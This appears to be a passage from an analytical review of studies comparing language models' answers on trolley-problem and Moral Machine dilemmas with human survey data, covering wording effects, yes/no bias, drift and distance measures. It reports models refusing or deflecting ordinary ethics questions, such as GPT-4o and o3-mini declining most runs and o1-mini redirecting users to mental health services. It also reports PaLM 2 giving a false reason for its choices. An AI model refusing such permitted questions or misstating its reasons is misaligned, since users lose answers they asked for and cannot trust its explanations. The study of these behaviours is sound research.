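Another way to get a spread of answers is to give the model different personas. Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI* with three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each prompt told the model to assume the identity of a person of a given age, nationality and gender "with all the typical stereotypes of this persona", to reason from that identity, and to state a decision. The researchers combined 71 ages, six nationalities and two genders into 852 personas, and wrote the prompts in six languages to match the nationalities. Another language model then classified the written answers by whether the persona had intervened.

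They compared the results with the answers people from the same six countries gave on the Moral Machine website. The table averages the six national shares with equal weight. The figures in parentheses are distances from people's answers, calculated for each nationality and then averaged.

| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 78% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% (0.10) | 84% (0.08) | 55% (0.12) |
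| Ministral 8B | 85% (0.11) | 89% (0.13) | 67% (0.24) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% (0.38) | 78% (0.11) | 36% (0.21) |

Of the three models, Llama comes closest to the human shares on every case. Its average distance on the switch case is 0.10, which is smaller than the 18-point (0.18) difference between the human surveys by Hauser and colleagues and by *Many Labs 2*. On these figures, it is hard to say that Llama fails to match the human share.

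Ministral's overall share on the switch case is within a percentage point of people's, but this is because its errors for different countries largely cancel out. It pulled the lever 27 points less often than French respondents when it played French people, and 17 points more often than Russian respondents when it played Russians. The same thing happens with Qwen on the loop case, where the overall shares are nearly identical although the average distance is 0.11.

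Of the three models, only Llama on average ranks the cases in the same order as people do, with the most support for the sacrifice in the switch case and the least in the footbridge case. Qwen chose the sacrifice far more often in the loop case than in the switch case. A model can thus be close to people on one case and far from them on the next, without following the human pattern across cases.

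All three models also exaggerated the differences between countries. In each of the six countries, between 81% and 91% of people would pull the lever. Qwen's figures ranged from 20% when answering as a French person to 80% as an American. The prompts changed language along with nationality, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The text that the paper prints as the French version of the switch case also describes the footbridge instead. This may be only a mistake in the paper, because the French personas did give different answers in the two cases, but the French figures are among the most extreme and it would be unwise to rely on them.

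Differences in the models and the instructions could explain why personas changed so much here but changed nothing in Park and colleagues' footbridge experiment. Hatemo and colleagues asked for stereotypes, so much of the variation may reflect how the models caricature Russians or Brazilians. It need not resemble the variation the same models would show if asked the plain question a thousand times.

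The personas also differed from the human respondents in gender and age. Half of the personas were women and their ages were evenly spread, whereas 69% of the human respondents were men and most were young. If age or gender affects people's answers, even a model that simulated every individual perfectly would not have reproduced the human totals.

### One answer from each model

Some studies compare the percentage of people who chose an option with a single answer from a model. Barabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, typed 12 moral scenarios into the web versions of ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at default settings. When a model declined to choose, they pressed it for a choice. The human answers came from their earlier studies of Iranians who speak Persian and English, some of whom had answered in their second language.

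In a scenario with three options, 26.9% of participants would push a stranger off the footbridge, 34% would throw a switch that sends the trolley toward one worker, and 39.2% would do nothing. Both models chose the switch. In a separate yes-or-no version of the footbridge case with 610 participants, 37% of those answering in Persian and 35% of those answering in English would push, while both models chose not to.

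Barabadi and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the details of a case and are not uniformly utilitarian. That is plausible, and a typical answer to each case is enough to support it. But the answers are very little evidence of whether the models reproduce the human shares. If two models each refused to push in 64% of runs, the same share as the participants, both would refuse in a single trial 41% of the time. On the three-option version, two models that matched the human shares would both throw the switch 12% of the time, so that result would be unusual but not proof of a mismatch.

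A single rating also can't show how much a model's ratings would vary if someone asked again. In another scenario, participants rated from 1 to 7 how moral it would be to use a comatose patient's organs to save five people. About 24% chose 1 and 18% chose 7. ChatGPT gave a rating of 1 and Claude a rating of 2, as many participants did.

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested more models but also took only one answer per model for each prompt. They gave 27 scenarios from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, a website with deliberately odd dilemmas, to 14 models from six companies. They posed each scenario under ten moral framings, for a total of 3,780 answers. In the original switch case, 73% of the 15.3 million votes on the website were for pulling the lever, and every model pulled it.

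If each of the 14 models had a 73% chance of pulling the lever, like the voters, all 14 would pull it only about 1% of the time. Their unanimity therefore means that the models as a group almost certainly favor pulling it more strongly than the voters do. But if each had a 90% chance, all 14 would pull it 23% of the time, so individual models could still vary quite a lot from run to run. The result does not establish that any one of them has collapsed to a single answer.

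Ding and colleagues also report a divergence between the models' distribution of decisions and the human votes. Each model answered each prompt only once, so any spread in the models' answers must come from pooling several models or scenarios. A low divergence would therefore not show that any single model varies its answers to the same prompt.

The human data are weak as well. The website counts votes rather than people, and the number of votes falls from 15.3 million on the first dilemma to 6.9 million on the last, so the later percentages reflect only those who were still playing. The models were instructed to answer as "an ethics expert", which the average visitor is not. The paper also reports the share of voters who would sacrifice themselves to save five people as 38% in its table but 82% in its text. The figure for the original case is consistent, but the large number of votes doesn't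 make it representative of any population.

### Do different models give the same answer?

A population of models could be as divided as a population of people even if each model always gave the same answer. The larger models released in 2024 and 2025 show little sign of such division on the switch case. All the models that Ding and colleagues tested pulled the lever, and they did so again when it would kill four people to save five, a choice that 68% of the website's votes supported. ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose the switch when Barabadi and colleagues gave them three options. A sample of a dozen such models would include none that leaves the lever alone, although about a quarter of the website's votes were for leaving it.

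The agreement does not extend to trolley-style dilemmas in general. In Ding and colleagues' results, all the models gave the same answer on 11 of the 27 scenarios. In one of these, they all pulled the lever to save five people at the cost of your life savings, while human votes split 57 to 43. The models disagreed on the other scenarios. For example, only about half pulled the lever when the trolley was heading toward five sentient robots. Even when models agree with one another, they may not side with most people. Without any moral framing, even the models that best matched the votes gave the majority's answer on only 59% of the scenarios.

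The footbridge case separates models more than the switch case does. GPT-3.5 rejected the push in essentially every run, and ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused it. But Ministral, playing different personas, pushed the man about two-thirds of the time, and Llama did so more than half the time. Some of this disagreement may come from the prompts, since the same model could answer differently when asked what is permissible, asked to make a decision, or told to impersonate a stereotype.

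## How much does the wording of the question change a model's answer?

Some models' answers depend almost entirely on the wording. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, endorsed pulling the lever in 14% of runs on one prompt and 100% of runs on another that described the same case. A model's answers to a single prompt can therefore be mixed for reasons mostly unrelated to disagreement, such as refusals, the order of the options or a bias toward the word "no", and the percentages alone don't show why.

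In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in several wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023).

### A split made mostly of refusals

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a model OpenAI trained to reason before answering. Their prompt referred to the trolley problem by name, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and told the model to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. They sent it to each model 1,000 times and did the same with a matching prompt about the footbridge.

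Asked about pulling the lever in the switch case, o1-mini answered yes in 99% of runs. GPT-4o answered yes in 41.5% and no in 30.7%, and gave no clear answer in most of the rest. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had become more utilitarian as its logical abilities grew. They also said that GPT-4o's mixed answers resembled human survey results. That resemblance is doubtful, because only 57% of GPT-4o's clear answers were yes, while 71% to 89% of people accepted the sacrifice in the three large surveys of this case.

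In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with the same version of GPT-4o and with GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o3-mini. He used o3-mini because it was the closest successor to o1-mini, which OpenAI had retired. Of these models, only o3 and o3-mini reason before answering. He ran the original prompts 1,000 times per model, then several variants 100 times each. One variant reversed the options to "No or Yes", another described the case instead of naming it, a third asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, and a fourth asked "Should you pull the lever?"

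The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model endorsed pulling the lever. Where the model refused or gave no clear answer in some runs, the percentage of those runs is in parentheses.

| Model | Original | Options reversed | Case described | "Permissible?" | "Should you?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 | 99 | 38 (3) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
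| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 (2) | 96 (4) |

On the original prompt, GPT-4o gave a clear answer in only 31 of 100 runs, and those answers were split almost evenly. Most of the apparent division was between answering and not answering. Some of the evasions were reasonable, since they asked which version of the trolley problem the user meant. When the prompt described the case, GPT-4o answered yes every time.

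Himmelreich thinks the advisory question "Should I...?" triggered the model's safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the described version also asks "Should I pull the lever?" and produced no refusals. As printed, the described and permissibility prompts also omit the request for the number of deaths, so the experiment can't isolate which change made GPT-4o answer.

A model that refuses under one wording does not always say yes when another wording gets it to answer. When the question was "Should *you* pull the lever?", GPT-4o almost stopped refusing, but it answered no in 59% of runs and yes in 38%. Himmelreich's conclusion that all four models converge on pulling the lever holds for the described and permissibility prompts, but not for this one.

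The reported share of yes answers can also depend on how a researcher treats refusals. In Himmelreich's 1,000 runs of the original lever prompt, GPT-4o answered yes in 30.3% and no in 20.7%. The other 49% mostly began with an apology and then either stopped or went on to discuss the dilemma. Refusals made up 13.7% of runs under a lenient rule that counts only the short ones, and 43.6% under a strict rule. Dropping refusals raises the yes share from 30% to 35% under the lenient rule and 54% under the strict one, and keeping only clear answers raises it to 59%.

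If refusals and evasions count as a separate answer, GPT-4o is closer to the Moral Machine respondents on the described prompt than on the original. The total variation distance is 0.19 on the described prompt and 0.51 on the original. GPT-4o chose the sacrifice every time on the described prompt, compared with 81% of the respondents.

A small open model showed a similar pattern. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave that model 31 versions of the trolley problem, which changed either the switching mechanism or the identities of the people, and kept one response to each. Nineteen responses recommended intervening, one recommended against it and 11 made no definite recommendation. The share in favor of intervening is 61% if those 11 count as votes for doing nothing and 95% if they are excluded.

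### The footbridge and the reasoning models

Himmelreich's footbridge results are nearly the reverse of his lever results. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man on any of the four prompts, while the reasoning models, which gave steady answers in the lever case, varied widely. The table again gives the percentage of runs that endorsed the act, with refusals and unclear answers in parentheses.

| Model | Original | Options reversed | Case described | "Permissible?" |
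|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 (3) |

These results weaken the claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, though they don't refute it. In the lever case, GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, answered yes in 99% of 1,000 runs of the original prompt, so reasoning can't be necessary for that answer. GPT-4o's low share of yes answers came largely from refusals. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made answers to the lever case more decisive and less sensitive to wording, rather than more utilitarian.

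The footbridge case gives more support to the claim that better reasoning leads to more utilitarian answers. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini endorsed the push in 71% of runs and o3 in 43%, while the other two models never did. But when the question was whether pushing is permissible, GPT-4o-mini approved most often and o3 approved in only 9% of runs. If the claim were true, o3 should also have approved more often than the less capable o3-mini, but it approved less often with both wordings. Four models from one company are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences in their training.

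The original footbridge prompt is a poor basis for any comparison. o1-mini endorsed the push in 40% of runs, but o3-mini did so in only 3% of 1,000 runs and refused in 89%. Pfeffer and colleagues believed that content restrictions caused most of o1-mini's refusals, and they dropped those refusals from one of their comparisons. Doing the same for o3-mini would raise its figure from 3% to 30%, but would leave only 115 runs, which may not be typical of the rest. In 28 runs, o1-mini treated the question as a real crisis and directed the user to mental health services instead of judging the push.

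GPT-4o-mini called pushing permissible in 92% of runs and recommended it in 0%, which could be consistent, since an act can be permissible without being recommended. Himmelreich is reluctant to draw strong conclusions from this model's answers, though. When he asked whether he should *not* pull the lever, it chose "Yes, don't pull the lever" in 91% of runs, although it had endorsed pulling it in every run of the original prompt. The o3 figures are harder to reconcile, since o3 endorsed pushing in 43% of runs but called it permissible in only 9%. The permissibility prompt named the case without describing it, which may account for some of the gap.

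### The same prompt on another day

Himmelreich collected his 1,000 responses on March 5, 2026, and ran the variants on March 14. On the original lever prompt, GPT-4o's yes share fell from 30% to 14% between those dates, although the model version and the wording were identical. Sampling error for 100 runs is about 4.6 percentage points here, so a 16-point fall is unlikely to be chance. In the first session, the share was between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the responses.

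Most of the change was in how often GPT-4o gave a clear answer. Refusals and unclear answers rose from 49% to 69%. Among clear answers, the yes share fell from 59% to 45%, but only 31 of the later runs gave a clear answer, so the difference could be chance. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model. OpenAI returns a code with each response, called a system fingerprint, that identifies the configuration used, but he had not recorded it.

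Drift looks less alarming in more recent models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave three models the same prompts again after three days to four weeks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8%. GPT-5.6-Luna did so only 85.6% of the time, but its average position on the dilemmas barely moved because its answers changed in both directions and the changes canceled out, as they would if each run were a fresh draw from the same distribution.

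Refusals were less stable in Huang's data too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse two veterinary dilemmas between two rounds of data collection. With a fixed reasoning budget, however, it answered all 480 rating questions about those dilemmas, while two other configurations refused at least 471 of them.

### Inaction and the word "no"

A model can also produce a false split even when it answers every time. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with people in four studies, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, the models and a representative American sample of 285 people answered 13 moral dilemmas, many of them based on real events, and nine problems about cooperation. On the moral dilemmas, the models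 preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so a simple attachment to moral rules wouldn't explain the preference.

The second study had 474 new participants and reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" changed places while the choice stayed the same. The models tended to answer "no" either way. In an example 404 Media based on the study's everyday dilemmas, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model might say "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on it. People did not show this bias, and according to the preprint's abstract, neither did GPT-4o.

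In the last study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the base version and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. This suggests that post-training caused the biases, at least in this family of models.

Models prefer inaction in these dilemmas, which are less famous than the trolley problem, but most recent models pull the lever in the trolley problem itself. They may have seen that standard answer so often in training that it outweighs any general preference for inaction.

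To see how a lean toward "no" can imitate disagreement, let $a_{\text{yes}}$ be the share of runs that choose to act when "yes" means acting, and $a_{\text{no}}$ the share that choose to act when "no" means acting. Then

$$\text{average support for acting} = \frac{a_{\text{yes}} + a_{\text{no}}}{2}, \qquad \text{pull toward "yes"} = a_{\text{yes}} - a_{\text{no}}$$

A model that always says "no" has $a_{\text{yes}} = 0$ and $a_{\text{no}} = 1$. Its average support is 50%, which looks like an evenly divided population, but its pull is −1, the strongest possible toward "no". A model that acts in half its runs under both wordings has the same average but a pull of zero, and unlike the first model, its spread remains when the question is reworded.

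Huang ran a much larger test of this kind, with 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. He separately varied the answer's word, its position on the page and its meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, had a total pull of −0.91, of which about −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. Turning on reasoning reduced the total pull by 0.70. Claude Opus 5, on its highest reasoning setting, had only small biases of every kind he measured, but newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones.

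A model that passes the yes/no test can still be biased in another way. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias between "yes" and "no", but when letters replaced those words, it showed a bias of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. Huang had reversed his questions by changing "approve" to "oppose". When he instead rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the bias shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, so the measured bias also depends on how the test is worded.

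The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model didn't strongly favor either answer, and disappeared where it strongly favored one. Researchers who look for dilemmas with mixed answers will therefore tend to find those most affected by wording.

The tendency to answer "no" also appears outside moral dilemmas. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with survey questions and found that they tended to say "no" whether or not "no" expressed agreement. In English, rewording neutral A/B questions as yes/no questions increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

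### Labels and positions

Models can also favor a particular label or position, so removing "yes" and "no" is not enough. When the options were reversed, GPT-3.5 mostly kept its footbridge answer but changed some of its other uniform answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, studied these biases in dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Takemoto had earlier used such dilemmas to compare models' preferences with people's, asking each model to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2".

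Oh and Demberg first reproduced Takemoto's results with a small Llama 2 model. They got a valid choice in about 80% of 50,000 scenarios and, like Takemoto, excluded the rest. They then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", which altered the model's decisions and often reversed its apparent preferences. Swapping the labels between the two outcomes also made a noticeable difference.

Oh and Demberg also found a problem in how Takemoto's method generated scenarios. Characters' attributes were unevenly distributed between the two labels, so a preference for a label could look like a moral preference. If choosing Case 1 would save the younger group in 60% of scenarios, a model that always chooses Case 1 will appear to favor the young in 60% of its decisions, even if it ignores age. When they generated a balanced set of scenarios, several preferences disappeared in some models, whose choices on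 those attributes looked random. The models did well on similar scenarios without a moral conflict, however they were worded, so misunderstanding the format is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Telling disagreement from artifact

To find out whether a mixed set of answers is a real spread, a researcher should describe the case in full, since "the trolley problem" covers several cases. The researcher should ask each question with its options in both orders, which *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) calls standard practice, and in a reversed form where "yes" means not acting. Refusals and evasions should be counted separately. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi and colleagues pressed the model for a choice whenever it declined, which hides how often it would not choose. The researcher should also repeat the whole test on another date and record the system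 fingerprint where the provider supplies one.

Testing a model with several wordings is better than using one, provided that they all ask the same question. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) offered 12 models compromises as well as the two original options. All 12 chose the compromises more often when the prompt stressed resolving the conflict than when it was neutral. The models were responding to an instruction about what matters, so it would be a mistake to count the difference as noise. It would also be a mistake to count a difference between answers to "permissible" and "should" as noise. Changing the order of the options, however, gives a model no such reason to answer differently.

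Results for each prompt should be kept separate. On Himmelreich's four footbridge prompts, GPT-4o-mini approved of pushing in 7%, 0%, 0% and 92% of runs. Pooling them would give about 25%, a plausible figure for a human survey. Variance can be split within and between prompts, just as it can within and between people, and here about 81% of it lies between prompts. Asking any one of these questions repeatedly would therefore produce very little of the apparent disagreement.

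By this standard, o3-mini's answers on the footbridge case are the best candidate for a real spread in Himmelreich's data. The model approved in 71% of runs when he described the case and in 53% when he asked about permissibility, and it never refused. But he did not reverse the options in either prompt, so their order could still explain part of the mix of answers.

Huang suggests avoiding fixed answers. He let models state a decision in their own words and had a second model classify it as favoring one course of action, the other, or neither. Models took a clear side in 97.5% of responses. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. The results also tracked the models' ratings of the same actions fairly closely. This method removes the influence of labels and printed options, but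 the wording of the question can still affect the answer.

### People are sensitive to wording too

People's judgments of the same acts can reverse when the response format changes, so it would be unfair to demand that models ignore every change of wording. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?*, it is unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people.

The most direct evidence that wording affects models more than people comes from Cheung and colleagues, who gave both the same reworded dilemmas. People's answers changed somewhat, but much less than the models' did. However, those models date from 2024 or earlier, and Huang tested newer ones without giving the same variants to people. Himmelreich also gave his prompts only to models. Some people might well respond to "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" by asking which version he meant,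 and a survey that requires an answer would not record that.

A model that matches human answers should shift as much as people do when the wording changes. If a new wording raises human approval by ten points, the model's approval should also rise by ten points, and a model that doesn't move at all must be wrong on at least one version. GPT-4o's share of yes answers in the lever case ranged from 14% to 100% across prompts, or from 39% to 100% counting only clear answers. Both ranges are far wider than the 18-point difference between the human surveys, which differ in sample and decade as well as wording.

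## Are models' preferences stronger than people's in the Moral Machine dilemmas?

Some are. Most of the larger commercial models released in 2023 and 2024 save humans over pets more consistently than people do, and some do the same for larger groups over smaller ones. But several have a weaker preference than people for saving the young, and many prefer to save the less fit, while people prefer to save the fit. These findings are averages over thousands of dilemmas, so they reveal little about how a model's answers to any single dilemma are split.

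### The survey and its measure

The human figures come from the main part of the Moral Machine website, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

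A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six attributes, with two dilemmas each: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or large, and higher or lower social status. The remaining dilemma has random characters. The website also varies three attributes throughout: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the car's passengers are at risk, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, and the researchers reported an average for each attribute rather than how people split on each dilemma.

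That average is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the change in the probability that a group survives when one attribute changes, averaged over everything else that varies. The researchers estimated it with a simple regression. For age, it is

$$\text{spared} = \beta_0 + \beta D + \varepsilon$$

Each dilemma supplies two rows of data, one per group. "Spared" is 1 for the group that the visitor saves and 0 for the other, $D$ is 1 for the younger group and 0 for the older, and the AMCE is $\beta$. Suppose that visitors face ten such dilemmas and save the younger group in seven. The rows for the younger groups average 0.7 and those for the older groups 0.3, so $\beta_0 = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.4$. (The real analysis also weights the rows, because some combinations of attributes come up more often than others.)

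One group always survives at the other's expense, so an AMCE converts directly into a share. If one kind of group survives in a share $s$ of dilemmas, its AMCE is $s - (1-s) = 2s - 1$. This is 0 for an even split, 1 if that kind always survives, and negative if the other kind survives more often. The table's human values for age and inaction come from the 2018 study, and the others are rounded figures from *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024).

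| People's preference | AMCE | Share of dilemmas in which they follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 80% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.6 | 80% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.4 | 70% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.3 | 65% |
| Fit over large | 0.2 | 60% |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 55% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

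These are worldwide averages from people who chose to visit the website, and preferences vary by country. The preference for sparing the young, for example, is much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in Latin America.

The AMCEs also depend on which groups the survey sets against each other. In the Moral Machine, a young group nearly always faced an old one. Awad and colleagues expected the AMCEs for species, age, gender, fitness and status to halve if the website also set similar groups against each other as often as different ones. A model's AMCEs are therefore comparable with people's only if the model faces the same mix of dilemmas.

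Forcing people to choose may also affect their answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the trolley-style choice produces people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally. A model could therefore match all nine human values without sharing people's views about how cars should behave.

### Exaggerated, weaker and reversed preferences

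The first large comparison tested models that are now several generations old. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) wrote the dilemmas as text and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a small Llama 2 to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-4 received 10,000 dilemmas and the others 50,000. He excluded answers that chose neither case, about 5% for the two OpenAI models and 20% for Llama 2. A larger Llama 2 gave almost no valid answers, so he left it out.

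Most of the models' preferences ran in the same direction as people's, but many were stronger. GPT-4 put more weight than people do on saving humans, larger groups and those obeying the law. Takemoto described the models' decisions as more "uncompromising" and suggested, without testing the idea, that training may reward confident predictions. But Llama 2 was nearly neutral between humans and pets, and PaLM 2 slightly preferred to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain such choices, it often gave the false reason that fewer people would die. Its negative AMCE for group size may therefore reflect misreading more than a moral preference.

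A year later, bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the comparison to 52 models. The table shows four attributes for three groups of these models. The GPT-4o column leaves out the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which behaved differently.

| AMCE | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
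| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Fit over large | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

All three groups prefer saving humans over animals more strongly than people do. People save the humans in about 80% of these dilemmas, and GPT-4 does so in more than 95%. All three groups prefer to save less fit people. The Claude models in the table save passengers over pedestrians, while the OpenAI models strongly favor pedestrians.

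Results for other attributes are just as mixed. The AMCE for saving more characters is above 0.9 for GPT-4 and close to 1 for o1-mini, but 0.7 for GPT-4o, nearly the same as for people. GPT-4o has a stronger preference than people for saving those who cross legally (0.8) and a weaker preference for saving the young (0.2). Later versions of GPT-3.5 show almost no preference based on age.

A strong preference can also vanish or reverse when a company updates a model. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash had an AMCE of −0.7 for pedestrians over passengers, and the next version had 0.7. Both preferences were far stronger than people's.

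Some of these effects may really be preferences for a label, because both studies generated their dilemmas by the method that Oh and Demberg found to be unbalanced. This is a more serious worry for an AMCE of 0.1 or −0.1 than for one of 0.9, which a preference for a label alone is unlikely to produce.

### How close is close?

To compare a model with people on all nine attributes at once, bin Ahmad and Takemoto use the Euclidean distance between the two sets of AMCEs. With $\delta_{h,s}$ for people's AMCE on attribute $s$ and $\delta_{m,s}$ for the model's,

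$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{9} (\delta_{h,s} - \delta_{m,s})^2}$$

The distances ranged from 0.6 for a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to 2.0 for two small Gemma 2 models. The median was 0.9 for commercial models and 1.2 for open ones.

We can judge the distance of 0.9 by comparing it with that of a hypothetical model that decides every dilemma by tossing a coin. All of this model's AMCEs would be zero, so its distance from people would be the square root of the sum of the squared human values, which is about 1.1. At least half of the open models were therefore farther from people than this model would be.

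If a model always sided with the human majority on species, number, age, status, fitness and gender, and ignored the other three attributes, its distance would be about 1.6. That is worse than the coin's distance, because the model's preferences on fitness and gender are absolute while people's are mild. A large total distance therefore doesn't show whether a model exaggerates human preferences, lacks them or reverses them.

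Larger models are usually closer to people's preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The distance fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only half of the variation, and he had to rely on published estimates of size for commercial models. On his simplest fitted line, the distance is about 1.4 for a model with a billion parameters, 1.1 for one with 10 billion, and 0.7 for one with a trillion. An average model therefore needs roughly 10 billion parameters to get as close as a coin flip.

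Models that reason at length before answering had preferences closer to people's than other models of the same size did, especially among small models. After Takemoto accounted for size, newer models were no closer than older ones, but this is weak evidence about progress over time because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, compared 19 models with people in 107 languages. They wrote 460 dilemmas, translated them by machine, and presented each with its two groups in both orders. To make refusals less likely, they ended the prompt with an unfinished sentence about which group the car should save. For each of six attributes, they calculated the share of dilemmas in which the model saved the humans, the larger group, the women, the young, the fit or those of higher status. They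 then calculated the Euclidean distance between these shares and the corresponding shares for human respondents.

Only three models, all from the Llama 3 and 3.1 families, had a distance from people below 0.6, out of a maximum of 2.45. GPT-4o-mini was the farthest. Jin and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of diversity, since its preferences were close to all or nothing and it saved humans over animals every time. Models' distances from people varied by language, but this variation was mostly unrelated to the number of speakers.

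These distances use shares, and a difference of 0.1 between two shares is a difference of 0.2 between AMCEs. A model that chose by coin flip, saving each side half the time, would have a distance of about 0.52 from the worldwide human averages. That would make it the closest or among the closest of the 19 models. A model that always picked the option listed first would get the same distance, because each dilemma appears in both orders. Being near the human shares is therefore only modest evidence that a model weighs lives as people do.

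### Why a matching average can hide a mismatch

Suppose people save the younger group 75% of the time in every age dilemma. One imaginary model does the same, saving the young in 75% of its runs on each dilemma. Another always gives the same answer to a given dilemma, but saves the young in 75% of the dilemmas and the old in the rest, perhaps because the old group is crossing legally in those. Both models have an AMCE of 0.5, the same as people.

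The two models differ greatly in how well they match the distribution of people's answers on single dilemmas. The model whose runs vary has a total variation distance of 0 on every dilemma. The model that never varies has a distance of 0.25 where it saves the young and 0.75 where it saves the old, for an average of 0.375. It has collapsed to a single answer on every dilemma, which can't be detected from its AMCE.

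In their multilingual study, Jin and colleagues credit Llama 3.1 70B with capturing people's preferences "probabilistically" and fault GPT-4o-mini for failing to. But they ran every model at temperature zero, which rules out any spread across runs, so Llama's moderate shares must come from answering different prompts differently. That variation may reflect sensitivity to the details of a dilemma or to the order of the options, but it isn't evidence that the model would give different answers to the same prompt.

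A very large AMCE is more informative, because a model that has one can't be evenly divided on many dilemmas. GPT-4's AMCE for group size was over 0.9, which means that it saved the larger group in more than 95% of dilemmas, so its answers to most individual dilemmas must be nearly uniform. People saved the larger group in about 80%, but they could have been almost unanimous on some dilemmas and evenly split on others, so the size of the mismatch on each is unknown.

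Measuring a model's spread on one case requires either its output probabilities or repeated samples. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) used repeated samples on less deadly versions of the dilemmas, in which a robot must decide whom to help first. In one, the robot can tutor either five failing students or two. Ng and Kasneci gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite each prompt 100 times at temperature 0.7, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

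When the models chose between helping a larger group and a smaller one, their answers were often so uniform that differences between countries disappeared. In the Moral Machine data, Japan has the weakest preference for saving more people of the 117 countries ranked, and the United States has a fairly strong one. A model that always helps the larger group can't reflect that difference. But the human benchmark ranks countries by strength of preference and gives no percentages for the robot dilemmas, so Ng and Kasneci could show that the models' answers varied little, but not how much less they varied than people's.

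### Random dropout

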